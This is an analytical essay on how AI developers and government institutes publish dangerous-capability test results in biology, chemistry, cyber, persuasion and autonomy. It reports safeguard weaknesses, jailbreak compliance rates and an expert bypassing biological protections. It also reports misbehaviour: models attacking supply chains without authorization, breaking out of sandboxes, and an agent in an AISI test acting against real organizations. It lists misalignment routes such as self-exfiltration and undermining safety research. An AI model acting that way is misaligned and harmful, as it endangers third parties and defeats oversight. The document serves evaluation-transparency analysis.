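The virology test also allows comparisons between companies. SecureBio's chart puts Claude Opus 5.5 near GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. Anthropic also used the test and, in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, credits the Center for AI Safety with contributing to that evaluation. Biology therefore has at least one shared public test, which is usually considered a strength of cyber reporting.

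The least flattering finding came from a benchmark of requests for help getting past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio tested models on it without the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests. Earlier pre-release models had still refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra tested this way refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused every request throughout.

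This closely resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It worked in biology because a developer can patch a weak safeguard, unlike a biological method. So the rule that biology results are too dangerous to publish covers fewer results than it seems to. It fits dangerous knowledge that a model might produce, but fits much less well for scores or for safeguard faults that the developer has already repaired.

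The case is less informative about faults that remain unfixed. An outside tester that finds a weakness the developer can't or won't fix has a much harder decision about whether to publish it, and readers may never learn of it.

### Chemistry

The "Biological and Chemical Capabilities" section of the GPT-6.2 card has one set of tests for High biological capabilities and another for Critical biological capabilities. It has no heading for tests of chemical capabilities.

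The pattern is even clearer in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026). Under "Biological and Chemical", OpenAI lists eight tests, on subjects such as laboratory protocols, virology troubleshooting and protein function. All eight appear to be biology. The part about the model's benefits covers medicinal chemistry, so OpenAI can evidently write chemistry tests.

Other developers also combine biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, where the company sets its thresholds, has one category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covers the same four risks in a single section.

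Outsiders cannot tell why OpenAI does not report separate results for chemical weapons. It may not run separate tests, it may have found nothing that merits its own section, or it may prefer not to publish the results. The first explanation seems most likely, since Anthropic's early testing concentrated on biology and a developer with limited time has a good reason to start with weapons that can spread.

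A shared rating for biology and chemistry can overstate or understate the danger. When OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 as High in biology and chemistry, readers naturally assume the rating covers both, even if all the evidence comes from virology and similar tests. The model might be much less useful for making a chemical weapon, and the rating would then exaggerate the danger. But a future model could also improve sharply at chemistry while its virology scores stay flat, as they nearly did this autumn, and the published tests might not detect the change.

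In practice, a joint verdict is cautious if it triggers the same safeguards for both fields. The main problem is that these cards contain very little to help an insurer, a legislator or a police force judge how far AI changes the risk of a chemical attack.

### Cyber

OpenAI first warned about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities before it released the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Few companies publish bad news about an unfinished product so quickly. OpenAI said it did so to be transparent with the public and with security researchers.

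In another post before the release, OpenAI gave an update on its preparations for a safe release and the remaining risks. It planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first, then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue program. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives the model's scores as 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, confirmed the Critical verdict and explained that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

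Anthropic reports on cyber in much the same way. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it called them its strongest models yet in cyber and reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Two of the tests it named involve real software. One is based on Firefox 147, a version of the web browser, and the other on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in widely used open-source programs. Besides its cards, the company keeps the running count of reported and patched flaws described earlier.

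Outsiders can check some of these cyber results, which is the big difference from biology. If a company says that its model found a flaw in Firefox, Firefox's developers can confirm it, and so can everyone else once the patch is out. So a published flaw is something like the number on Grossman's box of apples, which the buyer can check later by counting. Nobody outside Anthropic has a similar way to confirm that a biology report deserved 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and readers have to trust the graders.

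Cyber reports also have gaps. A score of 100% shows that a model has exceeded what a test can measure, but not by how much. Most published comparisons are between successive models, so they don't show whether a good human hacker would have done better or worse. Developers keep unpatched flaws secret at first and disclose them as patches come out, whereas the findings of OpenAI's two pandemic experts may stay secret for good. These two cases fit the prediction that hazard would delay publication in cyber and prevent it in biology, but two cases are limited evidence.

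Anthropic's formal verdicts may be clearer in biology. Mowshowitz's list of the 5.2 card's contents puts biological threats under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds, and cyber in a separate chapter. In its September summary, Anthropic discussed cyber by comparing its new models with its old ones. Readers therefore get a clearer threshold for biology than for cyber, but the evidence they get for biology is hazier.

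### Differences between companies

How much a reader learns also depends on the company, even in cyber, the supposedly open domain. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compares developers' tests. One cyber entry lists eight challenges that measure four skills, with details of the tools the model had and how other models performed. Another describes the kinds of attack the developer had in mind and how it designed its challenges, but gives far less that a reader could use to interpret a result.

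Google reported on these risks in a dedicated document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together and covers cyber, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research separately. The report came out almost a year before Gemini 4 Argon, so it is a poor guide to what Google publishes now. In its Grok 4.20 card, xAI gives weapons, cyber and manipulation equal place in the layout and says it will describe its methods and results for each.

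The comparison leaves out Chinese developers, and their absence shouldn't count as evidence that they publish nothing.

### What readers see first

The largest difference between the reporting on cyber and on biology may be in prominence. OpenAI opened its GPT-6 Astra card with the seven points it considered most important to know about the launch. The first was the Critical verdict in cyber, and none was about biology. The highlights of the GPT-6.2 card, as Mowshowitz summarizes them, also begin with cyber and don't single out biology. Yet the card's 16 pages on biology come before its pages on cyber.

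The launch announcements, which far more people read, follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 each have a heading for cybersecurity but none for biology. Someone who read only the announcements could easily conclude that cyber was the main danger, though the full cards make it hard to rank the two.

The danger of the information doesn't explain this well, because stating that a model is High in biology would be no more dangerous on the first page than on the seventh. A simpler explanation is that the cyber results were more newsworthy. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in any domain that the September card's overview mentions, while SecureBio and Mowshowitz both found little change in biology between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies also sell cyber skill to defenders. OpenAI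 planned Daybreak Blue for them, and Anthropic has a verification program for cyber customers.

But companies also sell models for their skill in biology. Anthropic runs a second verification program for the life sciences, and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum begins its tests with the model's benefits in medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research. A developer therefore has somewhat more to gain from advertising skill in biology than suggested earlier. Many legitimate customers want help with proteins, and much of the underlying knowledge also applies to pathogens, so a developer can present that knowledge as a scientific achievement in one chapter and as a risk in another.

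The Rosalind addendum also reverses the usual emphasis. It names eight biology tests but lists none under its single cyber heading.

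## Developers' reports on persuasion and autonomy

Persuasion and autonomy scores are of little use to attackers. If developers withheld results only because they could help attackers, they would report on both domains at least as fully as on cybersecurity. They do so for autonomy but not for persuasion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for persuasion, so their newest system cards contain no verdict on it.

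Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes more than 60 of its 186 pages to the danger that a model deliberately causes great harm on its own. Anthropic then gave outside researchers eleven weeks of access to the company, which led to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The table applies the six reporting items to both domains.

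| Reporting item | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Named test | None in OpenAI's tracked categories; Anthropic has a section on influence campaigns | AECI, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, Sunlight |
| Score | None tied to a threshold at OpenAI since April 2025 | Anthropic's AECI scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before |
| Human baseline | Professional writers, in OpenAI's 2024 tests | Anthropic's own researchers |
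| Result that would have changed the verdict | Google describes a threshold in words | OpenAI and Anthropic describe thresholds in words |
| Outside tester | AISI, in a study of its own | METR, AISI, Apollo Research |
| Statement of what is withheld | No verdict to attach one to | Anthropic and METR both publish one |

AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The speedrun is a restricted form of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report on it.

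### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI used to report on persuasion in some detail. From December 2023, its Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk thresholds, listed persuasion alongside cyber, weapons and autonomy. The GPT-4o system card of August 2024 rated the model Medium for persuasion, its highest rating in any category. In OpenAI's tests, the model's political articles and chats were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve cases. In a separate test of speech, the model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. The effect had almost vanished a week later.

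In February 2025 the company withheld the model behind its "deep research" tool from outside software developers while it reconsidered how to assess the risk of persuasion. In its old framework, the highest risk rating, Critical, meant that a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and no ethical experiment could establish that.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities it tracked. Under its revised framework, it would track an ability only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raised needed solutions from society as a whole. The company would instead rely on its rules for how models should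 behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

A campaign that swung a close election might cause no deaths and have no agreed monetary cost, so this definition would exclude it even if researchers could measure its effects well.

The same revision narrowed what OpenAI tracked in autonomy. OpenAI kept the thresholds for AI self-improvement, but made self-replication and the ability to work alone over long periods "research categories", which it would study without a formal threshold. The OpenAI card for GPT-6.2 still has only three tracked categories: biology and chemistry together, cyber, and AI self-improvement. None of the seven points at the front of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card was about persuasion. A reader therefore cannot tell from the tracked tests whether the 2026 models are more persuasive than GPT-4o was.

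### Google and Anthropic

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed its persuasion category, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model would reach the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company's report on Gemini 3 Pro that autumn included a section on harmful manipulation. Publishing a persuasion score is equally safe for both companies, so the danger of publishing can't explain their opposite decisions.

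Anthropic has never set a threshold for persuasion. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be a risk but said the ability was not yet understood well enough for it to make commitments. Its card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on malicious influence campaigns, but in Mowshowitz's outline that section is in a chapter on how safely the model acts as an agent, far from the chapter on thresholds. The placement suggests that Anthropic is mainly interested in whether the model will take part in such a campaign, rather than how many people the campaign would convince.

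Anthropic also publishes accounts of real misuse. In April 2025 it described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts and to decide when each should comment on, like or share a post. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, which has case studies from the previous nine months, Anthropic (2026) tries to estimate how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it, considering speed, scale and depth. These cases are more realistic than tests of volunteers' opinions on a sugar tax, but they have no comparison group and include only the people Anthropic caught.

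### Why there is so little on persuasion

The risk from persuasion is hard to measure. Shifts in opinion are small and fade quickly, as OpenAI's speech test showed, and paid participants read more attentively than voters scrolling on their phones. The harm may also depend more on how many people a campaign reaches than on how convincing each message is. But biology tests have a similar limitation, since answering virology questions is different from making a pathogen, and developers run them anyway. AISI has also run a large persuasion experiment and published it despite these difficulties.

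OpenAI may also have stopped tracking persuasion because it was the category in which GPT-4o had its worst rating. I doubt this was the main reason, because a Medium rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

 

Developers' priorities are the main reason for the uneven publication. A company that worries chiefly about mass death will reasonably work on biological risks first, but that choice is a judgment about which harms matter. OpenAI announced that judgment, so a missing persuasion result at OpenAI most likely means that nobody ran the test under its framework. Readers who judge by published results may still rank persuasion as the smallest risk.

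### Anthropic's Risk Report

The August Risk Report covers three dangers from the models Anthropic had by July 15, 2026: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is, roughly, one whose reasoning leads it toward conduct that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The report omits cyber, which Mowshowitz (2026) called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Someone who read only this document would therefore rank the dangers quite differently from someone who read only the launch announcements, which have a separate heading for cyber.

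The misalignment section lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. It then argues in eight numbered claims that the risk is low, lists four ways the argument could be wrong, and includes Claude's review of the argument. This layout makes it easy to disagree with particular claims. Mowshowitz accepted some and rejected others, including the claim that the list of eight routes was sufficient.

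He had been skeptical of these reports but decided that Anthropic was revealing a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming. One example is a lapse in the biological safeguards on contractors' chats, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic also gave scores for Model 2, a model it planned to use only internally. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On AECI it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimated to be about a month of progress. Readers who saw only the AECI scores would have concluded that Model 2 was little different from Mythos 5.

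Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with noticeably less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated: models now score too high for the tests to measure differences between them. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low and, in its September card, attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cyber tests.

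### What Anthropic redacted

The Risk Report has a section of less than a page called "Redaction scope and transparency", under changes to the company's scaling policy. In an earlier document on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave two grounds for removing text: that it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

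For autonomy, commercial reasons for withholding evidence seem to matter more. METR saw data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers.

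That reason is consistent with two motives, since a company might keep its training methods from rivals either to avoid a reckless race or to stay ahead. In both cases, the information probably becomes less sensitive as rivals catch up, so the economic theory of disclosure would predict a delay rather than a permanent gap. Anthropic could show that the redactions are temporary by releasing the passages in a year or two.

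Readers at least know that the evidence is missing. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. OpenAI's card gives much less information about what its two pandemic experts found.

In an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under stricter terms. They assessed the misalignment argument using only the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but redacted nothing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, also removed little that mattered to the conclusions. Heavy redaction came with the deepest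 access, so a long list of redactions may mean that the outside reviewers saw a lot.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and decided that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz had accepted the company's verdict on biology, but he rejected this one and accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. He began his objection with METR's estimate, published four days earlier, that progress at Anthropic was about 1.9 times as fast as before, and possibly up to three times.

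The estimate compares growth in AECI scores since October 2025 with growth in the previous 18 months. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that without the scores of internal models, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

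Anthropic had explained its reasoning in the September card for Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model was well below its human researchers in ability and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. It added that METR's findings were consistent with this. METR (2026) had based those findings mainly on 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic. It had also run some tests of its own over ten working days.

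The card for Mythos 5.2 includes a similar summary. METR (2026) found the new model substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. These observations date from September 23, before METR had finished the longer assessment to which the summary directs readers.

Both sides can therefore cite METR, partly because they are answering different questions. A model could double the speed of research while people remained indispensable, so evidence that it can't replace Anthropic's researchers does little to rebut Mowshowitz. The fact that the model is in line with trends doesn't help rebut him either, because a rising trend will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

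Still, the estimate is not conclusive evidence against Anthropic. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for only about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and research would be going about 1.7 times as fast because of AI. Whether that counts as dramatic depends on how one reads the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and called it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

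The more serious criticism concerns how Anthropic presented its uncertainty. In its public Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The redactions hid supporting evidence and also made a close call look more certain.

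METR had already challenged Anthropic's reasoning in a May review of the previous Risk Report. METR (2026) found that the argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of that argument rested on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Outsiders could make these objections because Anthropic had published its argument. The CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.2 was harder to dispute because it came without a triggering number.

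### OpenAI's verdict

Eight days after Anthropic's release, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public at that level. The smaller Sol had not reached High. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra had. The 2025 framework defined High as help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This definition is more concrete than "dramatic acceleration" but not much easier to measure.

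OpenAI put this verdict second among the card's highlights, just after cyber, so its reporting on autonomy is now prominent as well as detailed. OpenAI also reports extensively on loss of control. The alignment chapter in its September card for GPT-6 Astra runs from page 20 to page 43 and includes outside tests by AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. In one of OpenAI's own tests, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. OpenAI later added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable.

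### What the safety frameworks promise

Safety frameworks set out what a company will do about future models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

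No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them by a measurable condition, which helps explain why readers of the 2026 cards often can't tell what result would have changed a verdict. The grades cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

Part of the grading covered risk models, which trace how an ability could lead to harm. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks concentrated on predefined categories, such as cyber attack and weapons of mass destruction. For loss of control, the graders wanted safeguards, but companies mostly described open research questions. Anthropic's Risk Report, published eight months later, models misalignment most formally and treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons less formally. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card also has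 a threat-modeling section for AI self-improvement. The Risk Report does not model persuasion, and OpenAI no longer has a tracked category that would call for such a model.

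## What governments publish about their own tests

Government testers have no model to sell, so they have fewer reasons than developers to hide a bad result. They could therefore fill the gaps in developers' reports, which are widest in chemistry and persuasion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has partly filled both gaps, but in biology it publishes less about particular models than their developers do.

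AISI has tested models since November 2023 but can't compel a company to provide one. It depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI didn't regain access for 17 days.

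On September 28, during the interruption, AISI published an unflattering test of GPT-6 Astra, even though an institute in that position might try not to embarrass the companies. In simulations, the model attacked other people's software supply chains without authorization more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

### AISI's posts by domain

AISI announces many of its findings on its blog. The table sorts the 41 posts from February 2 to October 26, 2026 into one domain each, based on the main subject of the post's title and short summary. Posts about models misbehaving or escaping oversight count as autonomy, even if the test was a hacking exercise. Posts about partnerships, software tools, general methods and safeguards for several domains count as "other". The last column counts the posts whose title or summary names a model and gives a test result for it.

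| Domain | Posts | Posts with a result for a named model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cyber | 10 | 4 |
| Biology | 2 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 0 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 10 | 1 |
| Other | 17 | 0 |

Counting by AISI's own labels would give different totals, because 15 of the posts in the blog's listing have no label and AISI files its cyber and autonomy work under one heading, "Cyber & Autonomous Systems".

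The four cyber posts give results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, and two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A fifth post, on December 1, gave results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. No title or summary gives an equivalent biology score for a named model. This count misses any model that AISI names only in the body of a post or in the underlying paper.

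Five of the autonomy posts could also count as cyber, because they involve hacking tests, simulated attacks or models breaking out of a sealed test environment. Moving them would change the totals to 15 for cyber and 5 for autonomy, but biology would still have 2.

The count probably understates AISI's interest in cyber, because an accident interrupted that work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organizations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. A week later, AISI published a full technical report. It also stopped its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its testing only around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure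 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Few developers have published anything as embarrassing about their own testing. AISI is evidently willing to release bad news, including about itself, when the details would be of little use to an attacker.

### What the two biology posts cover

Both biology posts are about protective measures. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examines whether developers can make freely downloadable protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and left other abilities largely intact, but further training could undo it.

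Some developers of specialized biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, to protect a product or to limit misuse. The other post, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), introduces ReproBAIT, a test built with SecureBio that measures how well leading coding agents can reconstruct such tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, withholding part of a method gives much less protection. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, in which some rebuilt tools outperformed the originals, suggest that this protection is already weakening.

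That would change the usual argument about biology. There may still be no fix for a dangerous method, but keeping it secret may delay others for less time than it used to.

In the same post, AISI says its chemistry and biology team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. The small number of posts is therefore poor evidence that AISI does little biology testing. Much of the gap probably reflects tests that AISI ran but didn't publish, unlike the gap in OpenAI's publications on persuasion.

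### Zero Energy

AISI's December 1 post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is the best example of how much it will publish about cybersecurity. The post reports on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a weak route in its earlier ranges, but not in this one.

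*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Building and securing it took five months. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

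The result is more informative because Sol, a strong model from earlier in the year, failed the test. AISI also compared the result with one of OpenAI's criteria for Critical, that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, and concluded that the Astra models had done this. Readers can therefore see how the test supports OpenAI's verdict, which they can't do for Anthropic's CB-2 decision in biology.

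AISI was also open about the test's limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated defenses but no security staff watching it, so the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection.
- It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

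The setup error is the most serious of these, because gaining access is often a large part of an attack. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately next time. It also warned that the result shows only a minimum level of ability, since passing one range doesn't show how much more a model could do.

The post lacks a human baseline. Some news coverage contrasted the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months AISI had spent on the range. Thesis9 objected that this compares building a test with passing it. Neither figure shows how long a team of skilled human hackers would have needed.

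AISI can describe a fictional network without exposing a real company, and defenders can use what it learns. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organizations to reassess their resilience. Biology testers can also publish some information safely. They can use harmless organisms, as Sequitur Research did in its simulated laboratory, and a score alone doesn't reveal a method. The danger of disclosure is therefore a much better explanation for AISI withholding its biology tasks than for the lack of biology scores for named models.

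### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025, AISI published results for biology and the other four domains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Until then, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had "primarily shared" its results "within government channels and with AI companies", so its earlier silence did not mean that there was nothing to report.

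The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the official reasons for publishing, which were to improve transparency and public understanding, counter hype and misinformation, and give the public visible proof of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. Governments can have promotional motives too, though in this case the motive favored publishing more.

AISI's most useful results for readers of developers' system cards are on chemistry, because OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a shared rating that could hide differences like those AISI found. AISI has separate sets of more than 280 open-ended questions for chemistry and for biology. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first overtook the biology experts in 2024 and by 2025 were beating them by up to 60% in relative terms, while the models' performance in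 chemistry was catching up.

These sets measure general scientific knowledge and laboratory skill, so they don't show directly how much a model would help someone make a weapon. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse but publishes some results, including a comparison of how well novices wrote virus protocols with and without a model.

Most of the report's charts also show the best score so far at each date, without naming the model that achieved it. The line on such a chart can never fall. For example, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two biology tests, but a chart like this would have shown no change. The method is good for tracking what the most capable models can do, but it can make progress look steadier than it was.

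AISI says it pooled results to show general trends, not to compare models or developers, which is a different reason from the one it gives for withholding tasks. That is reasonable, but pooling leaves out information that a customer or legislator might want. For example, the report doesn't name the two leading models in one comparison of safeguards against biological misuse. An AISI expert got past the protections of one in ten minutes but needed more than seven hours for the other, which was released six months later.

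AISI pooled its cyber results in the same way, so the Trends Report treats the domains fairly equally. The imbalance appeared afterward, when AISI updated its cyber findings but not the others. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and it found that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. In 2026 it announced that the doubling had become faster, and by December the Zero Energy result had also superseded the finding about multi-stage attacks. AISI had promised regular editions of the Trends Report, but none of the 41 posts announces a second one. Its public view of biology is therefore still based on models released by October 2025.

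Old results can make a domain look calmer than it is, or make a problem look current after developers have fixed it.

The biology results made the news even though they were pooled. Transformer headlined its article about the report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. One article can't show how the press as a whole reacted, but an alarming biology result can evidently attract attention even when no model is named.

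### AISI's persuasion study

AISI's main work on persuasion is also from December 2025, so it falls just outside the count of posts. On December 4, AISI announced that the journal *Science* had published its study of how conversational AI changes political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models, and the researchers measured how much each participant's opinion shifted. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues.

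The main finding was that a model's persuasiveness depends more on how developers train and instruct it than on its size or its ability to tailor arguments to the listener. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The same methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

The study weakens the argument that developers publish little on persuasion because nobody can measure it. It doesn't establish how much harm persuasive models would do outside an experiment, but a developer could use a similar design to compare each new model with the last. The developer would also need to test a version trained to persuade, because the standard version may be a poor guide to what a determined campaign could build.

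The study also identifies methods that make a model more persuasive, which campaigners could use. AISI and *Science* published it anyway. So the British government has been more open about how to make a model more persuasive than about which model scores highest in biology.

AISI has not kept this evidence up to date either. Its two posts in this area in 2026 cover whether models disclose that they are AI when users ask, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Neither post tests how well the latest models change people's minds.

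### American tests, public and secret

Governments have published biology results for named models before. In November and December 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published results from joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both covered biology, cyber and software development. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce.

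Those two models were much weaker than today's, and a modest score is safer to publish than an alarming one. The governments may have later stopped publishing biology results for named models because they became more cautious as the models improved. A change in policy or in their relations with the companies could equally explain it.

CAISI's public work since then has given more prominence to cyber. In autumn 2025 it published scores for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics, alongside scores for American models. It also tested the models' safeguards using a common method of getting around them. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI gave no comparable score for help with biological weapons. In July 2026 it joined AISI in a preliminary assessment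 of the cyber capabilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

Chinese models did worse than American ones in both evaluations. A government that wants its AI industry to win customers has a reason to publish such results, whichever hazard was tested. The two evaluations are therefore weak evidence that CAISI decides what to publish based on domain.

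The US government is much less open about how it decides whether the most advanced American models can be released. Its testing framework, which followed an executive order in June 2026, is secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, and the government produced 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. He learned little beyond the names of two officials involved: Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer.

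US law lets agencies withhold classified information, companies' trade secrets and some internal deliberations, and a testing framework could easily contain all three. Keeping the test questions secret also stops developers from training on them. These are good reasons to keep parts of the framework secret, mainly test content and what companies disclose in confidence. They are much less convincing as reasons for withholding basic rules, such as which domains the government tests and who makes the final decision.

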